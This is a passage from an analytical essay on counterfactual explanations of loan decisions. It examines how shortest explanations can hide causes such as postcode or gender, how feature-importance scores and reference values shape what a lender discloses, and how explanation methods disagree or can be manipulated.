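Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and there are still competing definitions. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose an analysis that does not test for dependence under contingencies, and they argue that it handles more cases. The omission objection does not depend on which definition is right. Whatever one calls the postcode, the lender's model refuses some people because of it, and the shortest explanations leave this out.

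### How an incomplete explanation can hide bias

The omission is most serious when the missing feature is one the lender should not have used. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got it with a salary of €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man.

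Asher and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the bank's explanation is incomplete:

- **Deductive:** It doesn't state which other facts about her have to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that the higher salary leads to approval.
- **Global:** It doesn't give all the conditions that lead to this outcome for applicants in general.
- **Local:** It doesn't give the other changes that would have reversed the decision in her own case.

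Local incompleteness allows the bias to stay hidden. It can arise whenever a decision has at least two minimal changes that would reverse it. Asher and colleagues call all such decisions overdetermined, which is broader than the usual meaning. The woman's salary and gender are both but-for causes of the refusal, since changing either would have got her the loan, but the bank reported only one of them.

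An auditor could find the bias in the woman's case by resubmitting her application with only the gender changed. The same check on the postcode in the loan example would not change the decision, because the score falls only from 10 to 9. The auditor would have to change credit history and card balance as well before the postcode made a difference.

The formal test for bias in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* has the same blind spot. Let $P$ be a change to a sensitive factor, such as from woman to man, and $\Delta$ some other change to the application. The model $f$ has a biased dependency on the factor if, for some $\Delta$,

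$$f(x)=f(\Delta(x))=\text{denied}$$

$$f(P(x))=f(P(\Delta(x)))=\text{granted}$$

So $P$ has to reverse the decision by itself, both for the real application $x$ and for an altered one. The postcode does not do this for the applicant with 10 points.

Their rule for disclosure is stricter. For every sensitive factor, the explanation has to include a successful alternative in which that factor no longer counts against the applicant. If postcode is listed as sensitive, the lender has to report an alternative with the postcode mark cleared, and only the longest minimal set provides one. The rule depends on someone drawing up the list, which may be difficult because a sensitive factor need not be an input to the model. For example, a combination of other features may identify the women among the applicants even if the application form doesn't ask about gender.

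### Whether every explanation has to select

Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that nobody expects an explanation to mention every cause. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. The causal history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis thinks people who argue about "the cause" of the crash disagree only about which part of this history is most relevant to their purposes. On his account, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which is too long to give in full.

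Miller's review of psychological research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), concludes that people select causes in biased ways and rarely, if ever, expect an explanation to give the complete cause. An explanation that mentions income and card balance but not postcode would then be no worse than most everyday explanations.

But Lewis's theory does not support always giving the shortest explanation, because he lists several ways in which a true explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may rule out too few possibilities, fail to address what the recipient most wants to know, or leave a mistaken belief uncorrected. If someone suspects that the CIA was behind an event, a good explanation confirms or corrects that suspicion. Similarly, "income and card balance" doesn't answer the question of an applicant who suspects the lender of marking down their neighbourhood, and an applicant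 who wrongly assumes that the lender ignores postcodes will go on believing it.

Another version of the reply relies on contrast. A why-question usually has the form "why this rather than that?", and the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that answering it takes only the difference between the two cases. As *Explainable AI* (2017) puts Lipton's point, one can therefore give a complete answer without knowing all the causes. In Lewis's example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes, but it would have been a cause of visiting any of the other places too, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

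The question "Why was I refused rather than accepted?" doesn't specify which accepted application to compare with. Seven of the 16 possible applications in the loan example succeed, and the applicant's differences from them vary. An accepted neighbour has only a short credit history and the postcode counting against him, so the applicant differs from him in income and card balance. An accepted colleague has only an equally low income counting against her, so the applicant differs from her in credit history, card balance and postcode. If the applicant wants to know why the colleague got a loan, the right explanation is the one with three factors, although it is longer. A method that selects the shortest set of factors also determines the comparison, regardless of which one the applicant had in mind.

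Philosophers also disagree about how important contrast is to explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben's doubt that causal explanations are inherently contrastive, and his view that traditional theories could deal with contrast even if they were. The paper supports contrastive explanations of AI decisions partly for practical reasons, since they concern a single case and are easier to produce than an account of the whole model. Those are good reasons to use them, but they don't make the omitted features irrelevant.

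The features an explanation selects may also affect how people judge it. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six ways of explaining a loan denial, some limited to a few key features and others covering all the relevant factors. The paper hypothesized that how much people value an explanation depends on how well the selected features match what they already believe. If so, an applicant who already blames a low income may be content with an explanation that mentions income, and see no reason to ask about anything else.

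### Whether the omission is a legitimate simplification

Science has a stricter standard for what an explanation may leave out. Physicists use the ideal gas law even though it falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares such idealizations with methods for explaining AI decisions. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, an idealization is legitimate if it distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles have almost no effect on the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so ignoring them helps to show what does matter.

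One way to apply this standard is an elimination test. Take the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant, remove them from the input and check that the decision stays the same. If $b$ is the model, $X$ the full set of features and $I_e$ the set that explanation $e$ treats as irrelevant, the requirement is

$$b(X-Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subset I_e$$

The test gives different results for the three examples above.

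| Explanation | Features left out | Result of removing them | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: salary | Gender | Loan granted | No |
| Three-feature model: $x_1$ | $x_2$, $x_3$ | Sum falls to 0.4, output changes | No |
| Loan example: income and card balance | Credit history, postcode | 6 points, still denied | Yes |

The bank fails the test because its explanation conceals that gender made a difference. Income and card balance are enough for a denial on their own, so the lender can leave out postcode, call the other two factors irrelevant, and still pass.

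The other two explanations of the denial also pass, since income and credit history add up to 7 points, and credit history, card balance and postcode add up to 6. But the three explanations omit different features as irrelevant, and the longest omits even income. Strevens also wants the remaining set to be as small as possible. The longest explanation fails this condition because credit history and card balance already reach 5 without the postcode, so the full standard would favour the explanations that omit the postcode. When a decision is overdetermined, passing the test shows that the reported features were enough for the outcome, but the omitted ones may still have influenced it.

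Sullivan finds that counterfactual methods often fail the standard for a different reason: their simplifications don't suit their purpose. If the purpose is to understand the model, an explanation may leave out how features affect one another in the real world, particularly if the model leaves this out too. But if the purpose is to advise someone on how to get a different decision, those connections matter, and most methods aren't designed to represent them. Advice also has to leave out features that nobody can change, such as race or gender, even when they made the biggest difference to the decision. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the provider makes clear that the advice does not explain the decision.

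These conclusions come from conceptual analysis and assume that explanation methods aim at Strevens's kind of idealization. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test to these methods.

Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. Sullivan suggests that developers could likewise combine counterfactuals with SHAP and LIME scores. Developers would need a rule for weighing conflicting results, and several explanations at once may confuse people, so this approach may be useful only to engineers and auditors.

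### Reporting every minimal set

A more direct remedy is to report all the minimal sets. For the loan example, this takes one sentence: "You would have got the loan with (a) a higher income and a longer credit history, (b) a higher income and a lower card balance, or (c) a longer credit history, a lower card balance and a different postcode." This includes every actual cause, and the applicant can see that moving house alone would not be enough.

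This soon becomes impractical for larger models. Suppose a lender uses 20 marks worth one point each and refuses loans at 11 points or more. An applicant with all 20 marks must clear any 10 of them, which gives 184,756 minimal sets. With 40 marks and a refusal at 21 points, there are about 138 billion. Because the marks have equal weight, "any 10 of the 20" describes the whole first list, but a model with unequal weights and interactions may have no such summary. The best-first search described earlier stops by default after 30 rounds, so in a large model it may never reach the sets that contain a minor feature.

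Asher and colleagues agree that a complete list may be too long for people to grasp. They also see a long list as a warning about the model, because it suggests that the model has not captured the conditions for its predictions in a general way. For example, the developer may have chosen inputs that are too low-level.

A shorter explanation would list every feature that appears in at least one minimal set. The loan applicant would see four features, including postcode. But the list wouldn't show which changes work together, so the applicant might think a new address alone could help. For a large model, the list might also include almost every feature.

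Asher and colleagues would instead let the recipient direct the search. They model the exchange as a game between an applicant and a bank that would rather not reveal its bias. How long the applicant needs in order to get a fair explanation depends on what they may ask:

- **Another explanation:** The bank can keep offering irrelevant ones, and in the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially.
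- **The effect of changing particular features:** The applicant can steer the search, but the problem remains computationally hard.
- **A response to a challenge:** The applicant claims that certain features should have been enough, and the bank has to correct or complete the claim. The number of steps then grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals that the applicant needs.

If the applicant in the example claims that a salary of €50,000 should be enough, the bank has to supply the missing condition, such as being white. This works quickly because the rules oblige the bank to answer honestly. A real applicant would so need someone to enforce that obligation, and would also have to make the right challenge. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender uses postcodes is unlikely to ask about them, unless a regulator has already listed postcode as a factor that every explanation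 must address.

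## Why a changed feature need not be an important one

Even a complete list of the features behind a denial would not tell the applicant how much each one mattered. The second objection to counterfactual explanations is that people may assume the features named mattered most, which can easily be false. In the loan example, "with a higher income and a lower card balance, you would have got the loan" includes card balance, which is worth 2 points, but omits credit history, which is worth 3. The nearest-input search left out credit history because it is worth more and changing it would have overshot the target.

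Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a more serious case, in which an explanation that highlights whatever is easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race. The applicant might then believe that the outcome had been under their control. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn against concluding that a feature was irrelevant just because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law school trial, the counterfactuals changed race only for the Black students, although the same model assessed everyone.

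Whether people do read explanations this way is a question for experiments. The reason they would be wrong to do so is mathematical.

### How cost decides which feature changes

Suppose the score is linear, so that $f(x)=\sum_k w_k x_k$, and the distance is a weighted sum of changes:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k c_k\,|x_k-x'_k|$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the score, and $c_k$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If the score has to move by $g$ to flip the decision, changing feature $k$ alone requires a change of $g/|w_k|$, which costs

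$$\frac{c_k\,g}{|w_k|}$$

The feature that moves the score most per unit of distance is therefore the one with the largest $|w_k|/c_k$. Spreading the change over several features cannot shorten the total distance, because no other feature moves the score more per unit of distance. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that when all $c_k$ are equal, some nearest counterfactual changes only the feature with the largest $|w_k|$.

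In practice, a feature may reach a limit before the score has moved far enough, as every mark does in the loan example. The search then has to change other features as well. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) shows that the search is still a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem, with whole-number constraints for yes-or-no features.

A model from Kommiya Mothilal and Tan shows how cost can override weight. It has two features between 0 and 1, and its output is 1 when

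$$0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge 0.5$$

If both features are 1, the sum is 0.55, so it has to fall by just over 0.05 to change the output. This happens if $x_1$ falls by just over 0.11 or $x_2$ falls by just over 0.5. If the search penalizes a unit change in either feature equally, it changes $x_1$. But if it penalizes a unit change in $x_2$ less than about 0.22 times as much as one in $x_1$ (the ratio of the weights, 0.1 to 0.45), it changes $x_2$ instead, and the explanation names only the feature with the smaller weight.

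The values of $c_k$ usually come from the data. Under the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, $c_k$ is 1 divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, so the search tends to change features whose weight multiplied by spread is large. Whether income appears in an applicant's explanation therefore depends partly on how much other people's incomes vary.

Barocas and colleagues point out that two lenders with different training data might use different scales. One might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job, and the other $10,000. Suppose both use the same model, which adds 1 point for every $1,000 of income and 7 points for every year in the job, and a higher score is better. An applicant who is 14 points short needs either $14,000 more income or two more years in the job.

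| Lender's scale | Cost of $14,000 more | Cost of two more years | Explanation names |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 equals one year | 2.8 | 2 | Time in job |
| $10,000 equals one year | 1.4 | 2 | Income |

The applicant and the model are the same in both rows, so the difference between the explanations cannot reflect a difference in importance.

A more sophisticated distance does not remove this problem. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) treats the real input and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population, which keeps the counterfactual realistic. Its method can hold race fixed and let a credit score change only when the factors that affect it change. These improvements help someone seeking advice, but which features change still depends on the distance as well as the model.

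If the distance instead squares the changes before adding them up, the nearest counterfactual for a linear model with equal costs changes every feature in proportion to its weight. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ falls by about 0.106 and $x_2$ by about 0.024, a ratio of 4.5 to 1, which is also the ratio of their weights. Otto and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual is enough to recover every feature's relative weight, provided the recipient knows which distance the lender used. But the explanation then includes every feature with a nonzero weight, and it reveals the lender's model. Adding up absolute changes keeps the explanation short by leaving out the information about relative weight.

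### Counting how often a feature changes

One proposed repair is to generate many counterfactuals for the same case and count how often each feature changes. For $N$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_N$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,c_{i,j}\neq x_j\,]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the feature has changed and 0 if it has not. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan reason that a feature which has to change often must be important for changing the outcome.

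In the loan example, income, credit history and card balance each appear in two of the three minimal counterfactual sets, and postcode appears in one.

| Mark | Adverse points | Share of sets | Share adjusted for set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Short credit history | 3 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| High card balance | 2 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1/3 | 0.11 |

The count does restore credit history and postcode, but it treats income and card balance as equal, even though card balance has half as many points.

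Game theorists call the same count the Holler-Packel index and use it to measure voters' power. According to *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021), it is the only measure that meets four conditions for yes-or-no models in which adding a feature can push the decision in only one direction. Roughly, a feature in more sets must not score lower, interchangeable features must score the same, a feature that never matters must score zero, and the scores must add up to a total fixed by how many times features appear in the sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proves a similar result for counts over sufficient sets, which are sets of features whose actual values guarantee the decision.

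None of these conditions concerns the size of the sets, yet a feature that flips the decision together with one other feature arguably has more influence than one that needs two others. The Deegan-Packel index accounts for this by giving each set the same weight and dividing it equally among the set's features. The last column of the table applies this index to the loan example, where income now ranks first. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) considers both indices, among others, as candidate importance scores. It finds that clearly unsatisfactory results are harder to construct for Deegan-Packel, but that this index also lacks some desirable properties.

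The count has another weakness with continuous features, because a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan computed several scores, including LIME and SHAP, for the two-feature model at the point where both features are 1. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible orders of adding features.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0.45 | 0.1 |
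| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, relative to the median case | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, relative to the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency of change, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Frequency of change, Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Almost every counterfactual changed both features, so the frequencies are nearly equal although one weight is 4.5 times the other.

In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) address this by counting a change only if it exceeds a chosen share of the feature's range. When they applied the method to a model of loan approvals, the credit score often changed, but sometimes only slightly, so its count fell as they raised the minimum. The result therefore depends on the minimum chosen.

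### Comparisons with LIME and SHAP

On real data, the counts sometimes agree with other importance scores and sometimes differ completely. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan compared the counts with LIME and SHAP on three datasets. They generated one to eight counterfactuals for each of 200 test cases per dataset, then averaged the scores over those cases.

All the methods largely agreed on the LendingClub data, which has eight features. The lender had already combined several facts about each borrower into a loan grade, and this feature dominated the predictions. On census data, also with eight features, agreement fell as the number of counterfactuals rose.

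On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, the correlation between DiCE's counts and either LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25, and it sometimes became negative with more counterfactuals. LIME ranked the number of loans a person already had at the bank 13th and the number of people they had to support 18th, but these were the two most important features by DiCE's count in 98% of the test cases.

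DiCE's reward for variety probably accounts for some changes to less important features, but it cannot explain all of them. Wachter and colleagues' method has no such reward, and the feature it changed most often was ranked 16th by LIME. Its counts of how often each feature changed also agreed less with DiCE's counts than with LIME or SHAP. Since the two methods searched the same model and produced such different counts, the counts must partly reflect how each method searches.

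LIME and SHAP are not a neutral standard of feature importance either. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan regard them and counterfactuals as complementary, because counterfactuals identify features that can change an outcome, while LIME and SHAP tend to identify features that help produce it.

In their hospital case, which group of features ranked as most important depended on the explanation method. They examined a neural network that predicts whether a patient in an emergency department will be admitted. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, such as the severity of the patient's condition, 9 demographic ones, such as race, gender and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no features for the complaints that brought patients in. On average, the complaints ranked as most important under LIME, the demographic features under SHAP, and the triage features under DiCE's counts. The LIME and SHAP results were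 almost uncorrelated.

An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model was fair, because the patients' complaints seemed to matter most. The DiCE counts and SHAP would both have drawn attention to the demographic features. Here counterfactuals helped expose the influence of sensitive features to which LIME gave less weight, the reverse of what Barocas and colleagues feared. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan note that demographic details can be legitimate medical signals, so the finding would be a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. The counts are also less reliable in this case, because DiCE could not always find enough counterfactuals. When it was set to produce eight per patient, only 68% were distinct and changed the prediction.

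Some studies have found that counterfactuals and measures of feature importance largely agree. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) compared the average size of the changes in counterfactuals with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles the values of one feature. The two were very similar on all the datasets examined, and limits on which features the search could change explained some of the main differences. Keshtmand and colleagues also found broad agreement on their loan data between SHAP and how often counterfactuals changed each feature. They generated ten counterfactuals for each of 200 refused applications, and 76% of the counterfactuals changed the credit score, which ranked first by both methods. The length and size of the loan came next, but the rankings differed further down, where income was seventh by frequency of change and fourth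 by SHAP.

These results show that counterfactuals can identify a model's main features when averaged over many people, particularly if one feature dominates. The results are less reassuring for a single applicant. In a second test, on the severity of traffic accidents, Keshtmand and colleagues compared the overall frequencies with those for small groups of similar accidents. The correlation was 0.35 for experienced drivers and 0.50 for inexperienced drivers. These figures are rough because each group contained only five accidents, but a feature that matters little overall can evidently matter a lot in a particular kind of case.

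### Dividing the credit within one explanation

Another approach keeps a single counterfactual and scores the importance of each change in it. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) give the example of a rejected credit card applicant who would have been approved if they had been 28 instead of 20 and had a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200. Together, the changes raise the model's score from 0.2 to 0.95, above the 0.5 required for approval.

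Their simpler method makes the changes one at a time, choosing the most effective remaining change at each step, and records how much each one raises the score. The other method, CounterShapley, averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. In the example, it assigns 53.3% of the rise to salary and 46.7% to age, or about 0.40 and 0.35 points of the score. With either method, the numbers add up to the difference between the original score and the counterfactual one.

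The two methods can disagree when features interact. In another of the paper's examples, a loan application succeeds after changes to age, salary, sex and state. The step-by-step method gives salary the largest number, but only because it changes salary after sex and state. CounterShapley gives salary 23.2% and sex 40.6%. Changing sex has little effect by itself, but it makes the other changes more effective.

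The loan example has no interactions, so both methods assign 4 points to income and 2 to card balance. This corrects the impression that the two mattered equally. But credit history and postcode get no number, because the explanation doesn't change them. An applicant could easily take the missing numbers to mean zero importance, and precise percentages for the named features might encourage that reading.

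In their tests, Meulemeester and colleagues explained 1,000 predictions made by a simple linear model with five features. The feature with the smallest weight received a CounterShapley value in only about a quarter of the explanations, even though its weight in the model never changed. SHAP and LIME gave it a score every time.

### Whether there is one true importance

The objection assumes that features have a real order of importance and that the explanation gets it wrong. In the loan example, the points measure each feature's weight in the score, so the order they seem to make obvious need not apply to the decision the applicant received.

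One can measure a mark's power over the decision by going through the eight combinations of the other three marks and counting how often it makes the difference between a loan and a denial. Income does so in five combinations, credit history and card balance in three each, and postcode in one. Credit history and card balance have equal power, even though credit history has more points. The lender could swap their points, giving card balance 3 and credit history 2, without changing the outcome of any of the 16 possible applications.

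An explanation that names card balance and omits credit history therefore misleads readers about the score, but not about which of the two has more power over the decision. A better complaint about power over the decision would be that the explanation presents income and card balance as equals.

The difference can be greater in other models. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a decision that would flip if any one of three features changed, yet the third feature has a Shapley importance of zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over the different orders in which features can be added. Someone who relied on that number would dismiss a feature that could have reversed the decision.

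American credit law takes another approach, requiring lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Neither method tests what would have changed the decision, and it is unclear whether firms use them.

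The two methods can also give different results. Suppose the 16 possible applications in the loan example are equally common. Applicants who only just pass have 4 points, either from income alone or from credit history and postcode together. The last two columns show how many more adverse points the applicant has on each factor than the average person in the comparison group.

| Mark | Points in the score | Combinations decided | Gap from all applicants | Gap from those who just passed |
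|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 | 5 of 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Short credit history | 3 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| High card balance | 2 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first method ranks credit history above card balance and the second ranks it below, because nobody who just passed has a high card balance. Every column ranks income first or joint first and postcode last. The columns differ only in how they rank credit history and card balance, the two features that the original complaint was about.

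So there is no single order of importance that every explanation must respect, and Meulemeester and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of a correct explanation. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because an explanation can still mislead people about the kind of importance they have in mind. The nearest-input search combines a feature's weight in the score with its ease of change, so it does not measure any of the kinds of importance in the table.

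It is useful to know how easily a feature can be changed, but the formula measures this poorly. A change that is easy for one applicant may be hard for another, and the spread of incomes in the training data doesn't show how hard it would be for either to earn more. Barocas and colleagues add that people change their circumstances, which can alter several features at once. Someone who raises their income by finding a new job also resets their time in the job to zero, and may be refused again.

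They also argue that the two purposes of an explanation require selecting opposite features. Advice should highlight features that are easy to change. But people who want to know what a lender held against them, perhaps to challenge it, may most need to hear about the features they cannot change. If the applicant in the loan example could pay off the card in six months but would need years to build a credit history, naming the card balance would be good advice, even though credit history added more points to the score.

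## How the choice of counterfactual decides what is disclosed

Advice and accountability call for different explanations, but an applicant usually receives only one. Someone has chosen it from several true explanations, often just by configuring the software. The choice depends on what value each feature changes to, which combinations of values count as plausible, which features the search may change, and how long the explanation may be.

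### Choosing the reference value

The loan example has so far used the absence of the mark as the reference value of each feature. Another common choice is the typical value among applicants. If most applicants have a low income, the typical income is low, and changing this applicant's income to the reference value removes no points. Income can then never appear in an explanation.

| Mark that most applicants have | Explanations that remain |
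|---|---|
| None | All three |
| Low income | Credit history, card balance and postcode |
| Short credit history | Income and card balance |
| High card balance | Income and credit history |
| Postcode | Income and credit history; income and card balance |

The applicant and the model are the same in every row, but the lender has to mention the postcode where low incomes are typical and will never mention it where short credit histories are typical.

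Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar effect in data from Lending Club, an online platform on which investors fund other people's loans. They used 71,938 three-year loans with an interest rate of 13%. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of these loans to estimate the probability of default from a weighted sum of twelve features. A simulated lender considered the remaining loans and refused any with an estimated probability of default above 23%. The refusals are hypothetical, since Lending Club had issued all the loans.

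Using averages as reference values gave six explanations for the refusal of one loan application, Loan 1. Changing the features listed in any one row to their averages would have reversed the decision.

| Explanation | Features changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount |
| 2 | Income, lower end of credit score range |
| 3 | Income, upper end of credit score range |
| 4 | Income, length of credit history |
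| 5 | Income, monthly instalment |
| 6 | Income, revolving credit balance, share of revolving credit used |

The applicant asked to borrow $28,000, $16,122 more than the average loan, and earned $9,065 less than the average applicant. The lender could truthfully attribute its decision to the size of the loan without mentioning income, which appears in the other five explanations.

Loan 4 had fifteen explanations: the loan amount alone, income alone, twelve pairs of features and one set of four. Ten of the twelve features appear in at least one explanation. SHAP ranked the same features as most important for both loans, but the only explanation the two loans share is that the loan was too large.

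An average can be a poor comparison. A 20-year-old who borrows for tuition will have a shorter credit history than the average applicant, but so will most people in that position. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore tried a second reference value, the value expected for a similar applicant whom the system would approve. They estimated this value for each feature with a regression on the other eleven features. The table compares the two kinds of reference value for four refused applications.

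| | Loan 1 | Loan 2 | Loan 3 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount, compared with average | +$16,122 | +$15,722 | +$6,672 | +$12,372 |
| Loan amount, compared with expected | +$123 | +$79 | −$13 | +$1 |
| Income, compared with average | −$9,065 | −$9,065 | −$27,065 | −$15,065 |
| Income, compared with expected | −$32,568 | −$85,302 | −$29,903 | −$32,926 |

The excess in the loan amounts almost vanished, and the shortfall in income grew. For Loans 1, 2 and 4, the only remaining explanation was that the applicant earned too little. Loan 3 kept two others, each combining debt relative to income and a short credit history with a third feature. So an applicant whom the lender could have told to borrow less would now hear only about income, although the model had not changed.

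The gaps are probably so small because the monthly instalment was among the features that the regression used to predict the loan amount, rather than because similar applicants ask for similar amounts, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude. All the loans have the same interest rate and duration, so the instalment practically determines the amount. (For all four applications, the instalment's difference from its average is between 3.3% and 3.4% of the loan amount's difference from its average.) The regression could therefore have predicted almost any loan amount correctly, however unusual it was for that kind of applicant. A lender that used these reference values would hardly ever tell applicants that their loan was too large, even though nobody had decided to keep this from them.

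### Plausible and possible changes

Several of the explanations in the Lending Club study describe applications that nobody could submit. The platform records a credit score as a range only a few points wide, and the model treats the two ends as separate features. Eleven of Loan 4's fifteen explanations raise one end by 21 points and leave the other unchanged. Raising only the lower end puts it above the upper end. These explanations are still true of the model, which accepts any twelve numbers.

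A plausibility requirement would remove these explanations, but it can also remove informative ones. Suppose the lender in the points example has never had an applicant with both a short credit history and a low card balance. The model would have approved the application with "income and card balance" changed, but a search limited to combinations the lender has seen would reject that explanation because the altered application would still have a short credit history.

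Limiting the search to features that people can change has a similar effect. In the points example, it rules out the only explanation that mentions the postcode. If the applicant can't raise their income either, the lender has no counterfactual to offer, even though all four marks counted in the decision. A longer credit history and a lower card balance would still leave 5 points.

For Loan 4, Fernández-Loría and colleagues supposed that the applicant could change only the loan amount and income. Changing either one was enough for approval. When they lowered the maximum probability of default allowed for approval by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both. The restricted explanations are useful because they show this difference, whereas SHAP gave both features a weight of 0.5 in both cases. However, the applicant learns nothing from them about the credit score.

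What a person can change also depends on who is judging. Beretta (2026) argues in the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that no fixed formula can capture the effort a change requires, and presents a tool that lets people alter the features and explore the results. Beretta also argues that whether a change is feasible depends on how long it takes, and that advice that ignores time may make matters worse for people already disadvantaged.

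The length of an explanation depends on how the developer has divided up the features. Raising Loan 4's whole credit score to the average would have reversed the decision, but this counts as a two-feature explanation because the score enters the model as two features. A lender that reports only the shortest explanations would therefore give the loan amount or income and leave out the score. In the points example, the same policy hides the postcode.

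### Hidden assumptions and the lender's discretion

Even a well-chosen counterfactual has to be useful outside the model. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the belief that it will be. One is that the spread of the training data can put different features on a common scale. Scaling features this way means that two lenders with the same model could give different advice.

They also question whether a change in a feature corresponds to an action. An applicant can increase their income by changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. Waiting also lengthens their time in the job, so a smaller raise than the explanation specifies might be enough. If six more months in the job would secure the loan anyway, there is little point in working exhausting hours during that time to get the raise.

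Another assumption is that the loan can be considered separately from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will probably take it, even if a lender values long employment.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable and monotonic and has only two outcomes. To deal with instability, Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the lender had since replaced the model. But the promise may not be worth much if it doesn't specify the interest rate. An applicant might qualify for a high-interest loan by earning more, and for a lower-interest one by also reducing their debt. If the lender describes only the first option, the applicant may think the high rate is the best available.

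Barocas and colleagues use the interest rate to show how much power this discretion gives lenders. A lender could let the applicant name a target rate, choose one it considers suitable, or choose the one that earns it the most. It has the same discretion over which features to include and how difficult to consider each change. Disclosing only part of the model therefore gives the lender a new kind of power, even though explanations are supposed to return some power to the applicant.

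The obvious remedies have drawbacks. To tailor advice to an applicant, a lender would need to know about their health, family and plans, which would be a serious loss of privacy. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in the client's interest. Offering many explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would let applicants choose for themselves. But with enough answers they could reconstruct the model, so lenders that want to keep it secret are unlikely to agree. Barocas and colleagues are arguing from incentives, and don't show that lenders actually select explanations for profit.

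### Disagreement and manipulation

In *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), Brughmans, Melis and Martens compared 12 methods of generating counterfactual explanations on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing more than 192,000 explanations. They call the level of disagreement between the methods alarming. Someone with several explanations to choose from could include a feature they wanted to mention or leave out one they wanted to hide. A lender, for example, might be able to hide a feature just by switching methods, and an auditor who checked the chosen explanation against the model would find it correct.

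In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues went further and trained the model itself to influence what the search finds. Many methods start from the real input and improve it in small steps, so a slight difference at the start can lead to a very different result. The models they trained on loan and crime data seemed to treat groups fairly, because the counterfactuals for each group required similar amounts of change. But after a small, specific alteration to the input, the search found much easier changes for members of one group, in some cases up to 20 times smaller. An auditor who didn't know about the alteration would see no difference between the groups.

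Slack and colleagues' attack requires control over the model's training and exploits searches that can stop at different counterfactuals before reaching the nearest one, so a method that provably finds the nearest counterfactual would resist it. Such a method would not settle the disagreement that Brughmans and colleagues found, because someone would still have to define "nearest".

### Demands that no method can meet together

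Better methods cannot remove the need to choose between desirable properties. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define nine properties that one might want a counterfactual method to have, and prove that no method can have certain combinations of them for every model and case.

One of these combinations affects anyone who wants reliable advice. Let $x$ be the applicant's real application and $E$ a set of feature values that the explanation recommends. The first demand is success: every applicant gets at least one explanation. The second is novelty, which means that the explanation lists only values the applicant does not already have:

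$$E\cap x=\emptyset$$

The third is strong validity. Every application $y$ that contains the recommended values must get a different decision, whatever its other values are:

$$C(y)\neq C(x)\quad\text{for every } y\supseteq E$$

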